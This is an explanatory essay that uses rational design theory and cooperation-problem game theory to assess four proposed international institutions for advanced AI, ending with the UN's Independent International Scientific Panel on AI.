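# Matching proposed international AI institutions to the cooperation problems they solve

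## Cooperation problems and the design of international bodies

International institutions are explicit arrangements that states, and sometimes other actors, negotiate to require, forbid or permit certain behavior. Some have a staff and a headquarters, like the World Health Organization. Others, like the rules of diplomatic immunity, have no bureaucracy. They also differ in whom they admit and how they decide. The Group of Seven is limited to rich countries, while the United Nations is open to nearly every state. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives large economies more votes, while the UN General Assembly gives each member one.

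Since 2023 researchers have proposed new international bodies for advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly a scientific commission, a standards and monitoring organization, a benefit-sharing collaborative and a joint safety project. Each proposal rests on a view about what keeps states from cooperating. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argued that states shape an institution's features to fit the problem they want it to solve. Their examples come from trade, security and the environment.

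### Why states that would all gain may still fail

A cooperation problem is a feature of a situation that keeps states from reaching or keeping an agreement that would benefit them all. The lack of a world government to enforce agreements, which is the usual explanation, accounts for only part of the difficulty. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that nearly every attempt at cooperation passes through two stages and can fail at either. States first have to bargain over which agreement to adopt, because there are almost always many ways to write an arms, trade or environmental treaty and the parties rank them differently. They then have to keep the agreement, although each may do better by breaking it.

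Three simple games show the difficulties separately. In each game, two states choose between options A and B without knowing what the other will choose. Each pair of numbers gives State 1's payoff, then State 2's.

| Choices | Pure coordination | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| State 1 chooses A, State 2 chooses B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
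| State 1 chooses B, State 2 chooses A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Both choose B | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

In pure coordination, A and B are two technical standards, and the two states care only about adopting the same one. They can solve the problem with a short conversation. Once both have settled on A, a state that switches to B reduces its own payoff from 2 to 0, so the agreement needs no policing. Fearon gives air traffic control guidelines as an example of a nearly self-enforcing agreement.

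The battle of the sexes takes its name from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree on whether to see a ballet or a prize fight. Here too, both states do better with a common standard than with different ones, and neither would abandon a standard that both had adopted. But State 1 prefers A and State 2 prefers B, so each has a reason to hold out for its favorite, and both get nothing while they do.

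In the prisoner's dilemma, A means keeping an agreement and B means cheating on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the four payoffs the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1), the temptation to be the only cheat (5) and the sucker's payoff for being the only one who cooperates (0). If State 2 keeps the agreement, State 1 gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by cheating. If State 2 cheats, State 1 gets 0 by keeping the agreement and 1 by cheating. State 1 does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true of State 2, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Talking beforehand does not help, because each state would still do better by cheating and so neither can rely on the other's promise.

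That result holds for a single round. States usually meet again, and each can make its later conduct depend on what the other did before. The harshest such rule, which game theorists call the grim trigger, is to keep the agreement until the other side cheats and then cheat forever. Suppose a state values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1. Against a state that follows this rule, keeping the agreement forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good whenever d is 1/2 or more.

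Koremenos and colleagues suggest using this threshold to measure how bad an enforcement problem is. The more a state must care about the future for an agreement to hold, the worse the problem. The threshold depends on the issue and on how quickly states can detect cheating, not on their temperament. If a state can cheat for two rounds before the other notices, it collects 5 twice, and d has to reach about 0.71. With three hidden rounds, d has to reach about 0.79. Faster detection therefore makes a treaty easier to keep, even if the states' interests stay the same.

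Patience has a cost, however, and this is the main result of Fearon's paper. He models two states that must settle on one of two deals before they can begin to cooperate. Each deal z gives State 1 a benefit of z per unit of time and State 2 a benefit of 1 − z. State 1 prefers deal x and State 2 prefers deal y, with x larger than y. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and each pays a cost, c₁ or c₂, for every unit of time without cooperation. If both deals would hold once adopted, and the dispute does not end at once, the expected wait is

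t = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where r is the rate at which the states discount the future, so that a small r means patient states. Put x at 0.75, y at 0.25 and both costs at 0.5. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year the expected wait is about 3.3 years, and with a rate of 5 percent it is about 6.7 years. Patient states have more to win from the better deal, because they count its benefits over a longer period, and they lose less by waiting for it. So the concern for the future that lets states keep an agreement can also delay them in reaching one. The model is a simplification, as Fearon says, since real negotiators can usually divide the gains in more than two ways.

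### The problems and the design features

Koremenos and colleagues describe a situation by six variables, which cover both of Fearon's stages and several other difficulties.

A distribution problem exists when states prefer different versions of an agreement because each version divides the gains differently. For example, Canada and the United States know roughly how many West Coast salmon there are to catch, but they have to settle each country's share. Pure coordination games have no distribution problem. In a battle of the sexes game, the problem grows with the strength of the states' preferences. The problem is most severe when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

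An enforcement problem exists when states gain by cheating on an agreement even though all do better if everyone keeps it. Most issues combine this problem with disagreement over the terms, to varying degrees. If a first strike could paralyze an opponent, the fear of cheating on an arms treaty outweighs disagreement about the permitted number of weapons. In the last three rounds of trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), by contrast, the hard question was who would make which concessions.

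Number refers to how many actors matter to an issue and how unequal they are. Sulfur from factories in the American Midwest causes acid rain in Canada and New England, which concerns two countries, while greenhouse gases from the same factories concern many more. Inequality matters because on some issues, such as the supply of oil, many states take part but a few dominate.

The remaining three variables are kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about behavior means that states cannot tell whether others are keeping an agreement. A state that has renounced biological weapons, for example, may have no way of knowing whether its neighbor has really done so. Uncertainty about the state of the world means that states do not know what their own or others' actions will lead to. Several governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and none of them knows how much oil is there. Uncertainty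 about preferences means that states do not know what others want. India's nuclear tests, for example, could have reflected a wish to dominate Pakistan or to deter China.

A state will worry about cheating if it cannot observe its partner or doubts its partner's motives. Both are information problems, though Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) point out in *Rational Design*, the concluding article of the same journal issue, that scholars often classify them as enforcement problems. Better information can relieve these worries. A strict enforcement problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma above, remains even when every state has full information, and to solve it an institution has to change the incentive to cheat.

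The theory's other half consists of five design features, the things about an institution that states choose.

- Membership settles who belongs. NATO admits a new member only after it has met certain domestic political requirements and brought its military up to an agreed level.
- Scope settles which issues the arrangement covers. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty joins a promise to forgo nuclear weapons with an offer of peaceful nuclear technology.
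- Centralization is the extent to which a single body carries out important tasks. The IMF collects, evaluates and publishes figures on its members' international payments, so that members need not gather them separately.
- Control concerns how members make collective decisions, above all by what voting rules. In the UN Security Council the five permanent members can veto a resolution.
- Flexibility concerns how the rules cope with new circumstances. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules contain escape clauses, which let a government respond to a shock such as a sudden surge of steel imports without leaving the agreement.

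Centralization does not have to include enforcement, and its least intrusive form is gathering information. Membership is a choice, whereas number is a fact about the issue that exists before anyone founds an institution. This distinction can blur over time, because an earlier decision about who belongs to one body fixes how many states have a say in the next.

### Four assumptions and sixteen conjectures

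Koremenos and colleagues make four assumptions to connect the problems to the design features. States and other actors design institutions deliberately to advance their joint interests. They value future gains enough to support a cooperative arrangement. Setting up an institution and taking part in it takes resources for negotiation, information and safeguards. States are averse to risk, so they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same expected value.

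The assumption about future gains, which political scientists call the shadow of the future, matters most for anyone applying the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it means that d is over the threshold. Koremenos and colleagues defend it as a general condition of the modern world, where states deal with one another constantly, but they exclude crises in which immediate incentives outweigh everything else, and they grant that it varies from issue to issue. Where it fails, no voting rules or membership criteria will sustain an agreement, because states abandon institutions that do not serve their long-run interests. The theory is therefore a guide to how states will design a body when cooperation is possible, but it says little about whether cooperation is possible. Fearon's model also gives a reason to be careful with evidence from negotiations. States that expect every possible agreement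 to collapse have no reason to negotiate seriously, so serious talks tend to be about issues where enforcement looks manageable. Anyone who studies only those talks may wrongly conclude that bargaining is the main obstacle in general.

Each of the 16 conjectures links one problem to one design feature and holds everything else constant. The authors call them conjectures because they did not formally derive the whole set from a single model, although most of their reasoning draws on formal work.

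| Label | As this grows | States choose |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Enforcement problem | More restrictive membership |
| M2 | Uncertainty about preferences | More restrictive membership |
| M3 | Distribution problem | More inclusive membership |
| S1 | Number | Wider scope |
| S2 | Distribution problem | Wider scope |
| S3 | Enforcement problem | Wider scope |
| C1 | Uncertainty about behavior | More centralization |
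| C2 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More centralization |
| C3 | Number | More centralization |
| C4 | Enforcement problem | More centralization |
| V1 | Number | Less control for each individual member |
| V2 | Inequality among contributors (part of number) | More unequal control |
| V3 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More control for each individual member, to block bad outcomes |
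| F1 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More flexibility |
| F2 | Distribution problem | More flexibility |
| F3 | Number | Less flexibility |

Eight case studies in the same journal issue test the conjectures on subjects ranging from nineteenth-century trade talks to the treatment of prisoners of war. Koremenos and colleagues count nearly 70 percent of the findings as strongly positive and about 11 percent as strongly negative. Conjectures about uncertainty passed 13 of 14 tests and those about distribution passed seven of nine, but those about enforcement failed four of eight. None of the studies tested S1. Because the sample is small and the contributors tested only the conjectures most relevant to their own cases, the overall success rate is less informative than the differences between types of conjecture.

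### The reasoning behind the main conjectures

M1 rests partly on the familiar problem that the temptation to let others do the work grows with the size of the group. A small group can do better, particularly if it can reserve the benefits of cooperation for those who contribute. Koremenos and colleagues also take an argument about punishment from George Downs and David Rocke. If three states have a treaty and one keeps violating it, the other two must suspend their own cooperation each time to punish it, and they might be better off without the third. How far these arguments apply depends on the issue. An alliance can deny its protection to outsiders, but a country that stays out of an agreement on the ozone layer still benefits when the layer recovers.

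All three case studies that addressed M1, the conjecture that states restrict membership more when enforcement problems are more severe, went against it. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, who studied environmental agreements, give the clearest reason. If an upstream country pollutes a river that flows into its neighbor, an agreement that leaves out the polluter is pointless. Koremenos and colleagues add that states rarely expel anyone from international institutions, so the threat of exclusion seldom disciplines members. A small club therefore seems to solve an enforcement problem only if its members can withhold the benefit from outsiders and outsiders cannot undermine the result.

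M2 also favors restricted membership, but for the information it provides. If the entry requirements are demanding, only states that value the institution's goals will want to join, so others can infer something about a state's intentions from its decision to join. The WTO, for example, asks applicants to bring important domestic economic rules into line with its own. In one of the case studies, Andrew Kydd extended the argument to outsiders. He argued that strict entry criteria for NATO may reassure Russia, because an alliance with aggressive aims would expand faster and ask less of applicants.

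M3, by contrast, supports broader membership. When two states bargain and each worries about how it fares relative to the other, any advantage for one is a loss for the other, and they may prefer no deal to an uneven one. This worry weakens when many states take part. More members also allow more trades, since a state that does worse than one partner may do better than another. This is one attraction of multilateral trade agreements.

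S2 applies the idea of trading to issues. Suppose an agreement on one issue would bring State 1 a gain of 4 and State 2 a loss of 1, and an agreement on another issue would do the reverse. The losing state would refuse either agreement alone, but together they give each state a net gain of 3. This is called issue linkage. Gains on one issue make up for concessions on another, and linkage works best when each state cares most about a different issue. A payment can serve the same purpose. In the Rhine pollution dispute that Mitchell and Keilbach examined, the Netherlands, which was downstream and weaker, compensated France for curbing its pollution.

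Under S3, linking issues gives states a way to punish defection. The US government might give in to domestic pressure for a tariff on European wine if it did not expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. The mechanism is the same as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that the retaliation falls on a different issue instead of in a later round. States do not link every issue because each added issue lengthens the bargaining and gives some member another chance to hold up the whole agreement for better terms. A failure on one issue can also undo cooperation on the others.

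The first two conjectures on centralization, C1 and C2, concern information. States that cooperate by reciprocity have to know what their partners did. Under C1, when they cannot tell, a central body that collects reports can restore the conditions for reciprocity. It can also help them interpret what they see. For example, the WTO has to authorize retaliation in a trade dispute, so other members are unlikely to mistake the retaliation for a new violation. C2 covers cases where nobody knows what the consequences of an action will be. States then gain by pooling research and sharing its cost, as they do in Antarctica. Some may have reasons to withhold or misrepresent what they know, and a well-designed institution can structure the exchange so that they reveal more.

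C4 covers cases in which everyone is well informed but the temptation to cheat is too strong for reciprocity to contain. States may then do best to let a third party judge violations and, to some extent, punish them. They are wary of this and usually delegate far less than the power to coerce. WTO panels cannot force a state to comply, yet states typically obey their rulings. The 1998 OECD Anti-Bribery Convention leaves enforcement to national courts and relies on central inspections to check that governments police their own firms. The case studies support C4 less than a count of their results would indicate. According to Koremenos and colleagues, neither of its two clear successes involved states delegating power to a central international organization. One concerned private firms that chose arbitration tribunals, and the other concerned Europe's postwar payments system, where the central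 actor was essentially the United States.

V2 is close to common sense. States that contribute more to an institution, or whose participation is essential to it, will demand more say, and the others will grant it to keep them in. The founders of the UN gave the permanent members of the Security Council a veto because they thought the UN needed those states' military and financial support. The IMF weights its votes for similar reasons.

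V3, which predicts that states keep more individual control under uncertainty, assumes that states dislike risk. A state that cannot foresee the effects of an institution's decisions wants a way to stop the bad ones, either by a veto or by a rule that requires a large majority. C2 predicts that the same uncertainty leads states to strengthen a central body that can give them more knowledge. Institutions can provide both protection and knowledge, but sometimes one replaces the other. John Richards found that the governments that set up the postwar regime for international aviation relied on strong individual control where C2 would predict a stronger central body.

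F1 holds that states facing uncertainty look for agreements they can adjust, because a rigid commitment may turn out badly and refusing to commit may forgo large gains. For example, the parties to the Antarctic Treaty could change it only by unanimous consent for its first thirty years, while they learned how it worked in practice. After that, individual states could press for renegotiation under majority rule. All five case studies that addressed F1 supported it. But governments can abuse flexibility by reading an escape clause more broadly than intended, or by using a renegotiation to demand a larger share.

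### When the problems call for opposite designs

Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge a conflict within their own list. Under M1 an enforcement problem calls for few members, while under M3 a distribution problem calls for many, and most situations involve both problems. When governments negotiated limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, for example, each possible set of rules put different costs on different states, and the governments would still have to enforce whichever rules they chose. A membership rule cannot be both restrictive and inclusive, so it can address at most one of the two problems.

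They propose a more complex design that assigns a separate feature to each problem. States could restrict membership to deal with cheating and widen the scope of the agreement, as in S2, to compensate those who would otherwise lose from it. Similarly, in macroeconomic policy, a government with two goals generally needs two instruments. The table of conjectures also suggests an alternative, which is to admit many states to help with the bargaining and have a central body watch for violations, as in C1 and C4. But a larger group tends to leave each member with less control (V1) and make the rules harder to adjust (F3), and a state that is unsure of the future will want more control and more flexibility.

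The theory does not rank these combinations, and Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that they have no argument for when states will prefer one solution to another that addresses the same problem. Their case studies lean toward inclusive membership. All three cases that examined M3, which predicts inclusive membership, supported it, one with a qualification. None of the three that examined M1, which predicts restricted membership, supported it. This is a reason to doubt that a small club is the natural answer to cheating, but three cases for each conjecture are too few to rule it out.

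## The four proposals and how to match them to problems

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the tasks in governing advanced AI that might need an international body and groups them into four model institutions. Its eleven authors, from AI companies and universities, include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Duncan Snidal, who also helped write the rational design theory. The paper sorts the institutions by the work each would do and does not apply that theory, so the cooperation problem each would solve has to be worked out separately.

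### Eight functions, four objectives and four bodies

Ho and colleagues give two main reasons for acting internationally. First, companies might not design or price their systems for the societies that could benefit most. Second, an accident or misuse in one country can harm others, so a state that regulates well is still exposed to risks that other states allow.

They derive eight functions from these reasons. Four concern research and access: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems) and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power, data and the models themselves. They then assign the functions to four bodies.

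- The scientific commission, which they call a Commission on Frontier AI, would convene experts to assess the evidence and establish what they agree on. One precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.
- The standards and monitoring organization, or Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance. Precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.
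- The benefit-sharing collaborative, or Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI and distributes it. A similar partnership, Gavi, negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries.
- The joint safety project, or AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. It would follow the pattern of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

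Ho and colleagues also rate whether each function would serve four objectives. Their ratings rest on argument, not measurement.

| Function | Body | Spread beneficial technology | Harmonize regulation | Ensure safe development and use | Manage geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Joint safety project | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Scientific commission | Yes | No | Yes | No |
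| Develop frontier AI | Benefit-sharing collaborative | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute and enable access | Benefit-sharing collaborative | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set standards | Standards and monitoring organization | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help apply standards | Standards and monitoring organization | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | Standards and monitoring organization | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
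| Control inputs | Standards and monitoring organization | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

The last column concerns pressures that arise from rivalry between states, such as the fear that strict rules at home will give a competitor the lead. Only two functions, monitoring and control of inputs, get a "Yes" there. Both belong to the standards and monitoring organization, but they are its least certain functions. Ho and colleagues say only that the organization might monitor compliance, and they expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. Their table lists control of inputs under this organization, but their description of what it would do leaves that function out. Their one existing example of such control is the American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which are measures some states took against another, not an agreement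 between them. An organization that only wrote standards and helped states apply them would have no "Yes" in the last column.

Safety research, the only function of the joint safety project, has the weakest ratings, with a single "Maybe". Ho and colleagues doubt that companies would give the project enough access to their models, and they worry that it would draw researchers away from the labs that build frontier systems. Building consensus gets a "Yes" for two objectives, but a "Yes" means that the function would help if a body could perform it. They are unsure whether a commission could produce a consensus while the science is limited and governments have a stake in the answer.

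They do not claim that their list of functions is complete or that their grouping is the best one, and other researchers have considered a broader range of proposals. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. They place the scientific commission under scientific consensus-building. The standards and monitoring organization spans two models, the coordination of policy and the enforcement of standards or restrictions. The joint safety project corresponds to international joint research, and the benefit-sharing collaborative to the distribution of benefits or access. None of the four bodies corresponds to the remaining two models, which are political consensus-building and norm-setting (the work of forums like the G20) and stabilization and emergency response.

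States can also govern AI internationally without founding a new body. They can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, apply existing international law, or adapt an organization they already have. Maas and Villalobos caution that states have often preferred to extend existing norms and organizations rather than create new ones.

For anyone who wants a new body, they list several open questions: whether it should combine functions, whether it should be centralized, whether an informal club would do at first, whether it should decide by consensus or by majority, and how it should update its mandate. These questions are close to the five design features in rational design theory (scope, centralization, membership, control and flexibility), and the theory offers a way to approach them.

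### From objectives to cooperation problems

The ratings by Ho and colleagues connect functions to objectives, but states can miss the same objective because of different cooperation problems. States might fail to make AI development safe because nobody knows which systems are dangerous. They might agree on the dangers, but each gain by relaxing its own rules while the others keep theirs. Or they might trust one another to comply but disagree over who should bear the burden. The ratings for safe development are the same in all three cases, but rational design theory points toward pooled research in the first, monitoring and penalties in the second, and broad membership or compensation in the third.

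The reasons Ho and colleagues give for each body suggest which problem they have in mind. They propose the scientific commission because disagreement among experts hinders collective action, which is uncertainty about the state of the world. They recommend monitoring where states have incentives to undercut each other's commitments, which is an enforcement problem, and add that states may fear secret violations, which is uncertainty about behavior. They propose the benefit-sharing collaborative because many societies cannot afford to develop advanced systems, so the gains would be unequal. This is a distribution problem if it makes states disagree about the terms of cooperation. They justify the joint safety project by treating AI safety as a public good, meaning that everyone can use it without using it up and no one can be excluded from it. Each state then has a reason to let others pay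 for the research.

These are the assumptions behind the proposals, and each could be wrong. A more careful match takes four steps.

1. Name an agreement that would benefit all the states concerned, and say what keeps them from reaching or keeping it.
2. Score the situation on the theory's six variables and give a reason for each score.
3. Read off the design features that the conjectures link to those scores, and note any conflicts.
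4. Compare the result with the proposed body. A mismatch may mean that the design is poor, or that its proponents were thinking of a different problem.

Aviation safety is a simple test case. Airlines fly into other countries, so every government gains if the others supervise their own airlines properly. The situation could be scored as follows.

| Variable | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution problem | Low | Governments want much the same standards, though poorer ones find them harder to afford |
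| Enforcement problem | Medium | Lax supervision saves money, but a country's own passengers share the risk |
| Number | High | Nearly every state has airports or airlines |
| Uncertainty about behavior | High | Outsiders cannot easily see whether a country's inspectors do their job |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | Medium | Investigators learn from accidents, but new aircraft can have new faults |
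| Uncertainty about preferences | Low | No government wants crashes |

The high scores for number of states and for uncertainty about behavior both point to a central body that collects information (C3 and C1). The large number of states also implies that each will have less control (V1). The enforcement problem points to some restriction on membership (M1). The theory is mixed on flexibility, since uncertainty favors it (F1) and a large number of states weighs against it (F3).

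ICAO fits the prediction about centralization well. According to Ho and colleagues, it monitors whether states adopt recommended regulations, and in some cases bodies of this type also check whether governments enforce them. It does not fit the prediction about membership, because nearly every state belongs. But Ho and colleagues also report that states ban flights from countries without ICAO certification. Governments can therefore penalize poor supervision by withholding access to their airspace instead of membership, while ICAO continues to monitor the countries that most need it. M1 leaves out this option because it covers only membership.

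The scores apply to a particular problem, not to a whole industry. John Richards's case study of aviation concerned markets and fares. American airlines were more efficient than British ones after the Second World War, so the United States wanted competition and Britain wanted tighter regulation, which created a serious distribution problem. According to Koremenos and colleagues, governments settled routes and passenger numbers in bilateral agreements, while the International Air Transport Association set fares on major routes by unanimous agreement. Its inspectors could fine airlines for charging the wrong price. Scoring aviation as a single issue would miss this difference between routes and fares, and AI covers at least as many separate issues.

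### How far to trust the method

The scores in the aviation example are judgments, and another analyst might rate the enforcement problem high and expect a stricter body. In *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, Duffield (2003) accepted the theory's basic approach but objected that its founders gave no guidance on measurement. He argued that every international issue involves some uncertainty, so recording only that it is present cannot explain why institutions differ. Yet many of the case studies recorded little more than that. The method is therefore more useful when a score is clearly high or low than when two problems are about equally severe.

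The 2001 case studies supported most of the conjectures, but Duffield thought the evidence thin. By his count, nine of the 16 conjectures had come up in two or fewer cases. Of the other seven, the evidence consistently supported only F1. He also questioned some of the successes. For example, Andrew Kydd's study of NATO's entry criteria supported M2 with a formal model that assumed different levels of uncertainty, not with a close examination of the evidence. Five of the eight studies dealt with economic issues and none with science and technology. Predictions about enforcement, which matter most for any agreement to restrain AI development, failed half of their tests.

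Duffield also criticized how the theory treats centralization. It covers which tasks a central body performs but not whether the full membership, a small group of states or an independent staff performs them, which makes a difference. It also fails to separate authority from capability. For example, an AI monitoring body could have the legal right to inspect data centers but lack the technical means to learn anything from a visit.

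His criticism of the theory's scope is less damaging here. The theory leaves out both unwritten norms and the rules that strong states impose on weak ones, but states would negotiate all four proposed bodies. However, the theory does not cover the export controls on chips.

A more serious gap is that the theory does not explain what causes the cooperation problems. Duffield argued that distribution and enforcement problems result from states' interests, power and beliefs, and that the theory should include these directly, along with existing institutions. Koremenos and colleagues had defended the omission of power in 2001. They reasoned that leaving out a variable distorts the results only if it is correlated with the remaining variables, and they saw no reason to expect such a correlation. For instance, uncertainty about the climate does not depend on who is powerful. They added that power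 is hard to measure because it varies by issue. North Korea was far weaker than the United States, but it was so isolated that sanctions had little effect on it, and the United States ended up offering it nuclear reactors to keep it from developing weapons. Duffield replied that power does affect the other variables, because it changes how much a state loses when others cheat. This seems right for enforcement. A state that could absorb a rival's violation has less to fear from a treaty than one that could not, so a single score for all the parties may hide the main difficulty.

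Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, tested how power and domestic politics affect whether states found a body by binding treaty or by a looser understanding. The number of informal organizations, such as the G20, grew from 31 in 1975 to 179 in 2005, about a third of all intergovernmental organizations. Theorists of rational design attribute this growth to changes in the problems states face. Roger looked instead at who negotiates. Elected politicians tend to prefer treaties, which bring prestige and bind their successors, but they accept less formal arrangements when opponents at home could block ratification. Independent regulators prefer informal bodies because these keep politicians out of their work. If states disagree, the one with more bargaining power usually gets its way. For example, when opposition in Congress blocked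 the planned International Trade Organization in the 1940s, the United States built up the less formal GATT, and European governments had to go along.

Roger examined 90 organizations that 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, created between 1950 and 2005. He classified each country's delegates by whether they came from an independent agency, and gave larger economies more weight. The nature of the cooperation problem had some effect on how formal an organization was, but domestic constraints and the negotiators' independence had a powerful effect. He concluded that many informal organizations may be poorly matched to their problems. His sample leaves out China, and the argument about elections applies less well to autocracies. Still, his result suggests that a loose network could emerge where the theory predicts a treaty organization, simply because regulators led the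 talks.

Wendt (2001), in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, raised a different doubt in the same journal issue that introduced the theory. He argued that the project neglects rival explanations and deeper causes, and that it explains past choices, while people who design institutions need to know what will work and which values to pursue. This matters for matching because a proposal could resemble what states usually choose and still fail. Koremenos and colleagues agreed that someone should study effectiveness, but they had set the question aside. They offered only the indirect argument that their theory, which assumes states choose effective designs, had predicted states' choices fairly well. A good match is thus better evidence that states would accept a body than that it would succeed.

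Wendt also pointed out that the theory treats uncertainty as if states knew the possible outcomes and their odds. States may be unable even to list the outcomes, which fairly describes many disputes about future AI systems. Koremenos and colleagues conceded the point but answered that states seldom build extensive institutions under that kind of uncertainty. In the first years of negotiations on global warming, governments worked mainly on a common understanding of the problem, and progress on institutions depended closely on progress toward that understanding.

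## Shared knowledge first: a scientific commission

Supporters of a scientific commission draw on the same climate history. They argue that governments cannot agree on measures for AI until they share an account of its risks and benefits, and they want an international body to write that account. The United Nations founded such a body in 2025, so researchers can now compare the theory's predictions with a working institution.

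### Why knowledge might have to come first

Suppose two states would each lose 100 in an AI disaster, and a safety rule that costs each of them 5 would prevent it. State 1 puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent, so it expects to lose 20 without the rule and wants it. State 2 puts the chance at 2 percent, expects to lose only 2, and refuses. The two states want the same things and neither plans to cheat, but they still cannot agree. If both came to believe the chance was 10 percent, each would expect to gain 5 from the rule. At 3 percent, both would reject it. Shared knowledge therefore helps states agree on measures that the evidence supports, but it can also end support for a measure.

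Ho and colleagues argue that AI is in this position. Experts disagree even about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and the disagreement may grow as AI systems have more and larger effects. Some dangers may require international action before any harm has occurred, but governments have little basis for preparing without a widely accepted account of where AI is heading. Ho and colleagues therefore see consensus among an internationally representative group of experts as a promising first step. Their paper cites several earlier calls for such a body. According to Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, the UN panel came directly from a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

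The panel's founders also argue for it on grounds of equality. Few governments can examine the most capable systems themselves. Newsday reported Secretary-General António Guterres's hope that the panel would let all member states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. According to the panel's press release, summarized in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), governments are making major decisions based on conflicting sources that do not always reflect local conditions. All of these arguments rest on the disputed assumption that governments will follow scientific consensus.

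### What the theory predicts, and what the climate panel does

When the state of the world is uncertain, C2 predicts a central body that pools information, F1 predicts a flexible arrangement, and V3 predicts that each state will have a way to block bad outcomes.

The enforcement problem is small. A state that ignores a scientific report gains nothing at the others' expense, so M1 gives no reason to restrict membership. Excluding a country would also achieve little, since anyone can read the published findings. But free access gives each state a reason to let others pay. The UN panel lists three governments (Germany, Japan and Spain) and one private fund as donors.

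The IPCC, the climate panel, fits V3 closely. According to Ho and colleagues, it adopts its key documents by consensus. Government representatives and scientists go through the text line by line, so any government can hold up a sentence. Every amendment must be consistent with the longer scientific report that the text summarizes, so a government can get a finding softened but should not be able to insert a claim that the report contradicts. A government would most want to block an official finding that others could use to press it for costly action. Ho and colleagues suggest this method for a commission whose main concern is legitimacy, and a government that has approved every line will find it harder to disown the result.

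The IPCC's process is slow, taking six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Government approval takes up only part of that time. Repeated reviews of the drafts also slow the process, but they protect the reports' quality. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. Six years is a very long time in AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held, the length would increase at least a thousandfold during one six-year cycle.

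### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is the formal basis of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, carrying out a commitment that UN members had made a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its task is to synthesize and analyze existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it can add thematic briefs. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The members elect two co-chairs,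 one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to recommend 40 candidates from an open call, taking account of expertise, region and gender. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Guterres reported in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

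On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favor.

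The design is centralized, open to every UN member and easy to adjust, as C2, M1 and F1 predict. But no state can veto a finding or block a member, which is the opposite of what V3 predicts. This may be because a report without recommendations gives governments less to fear, or because so many states are involved, since V1 predicts that each state will have less control as the number grows. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries did seek some control in the negotiations, through a modest channel for government guidance and a larger part in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any such influence.

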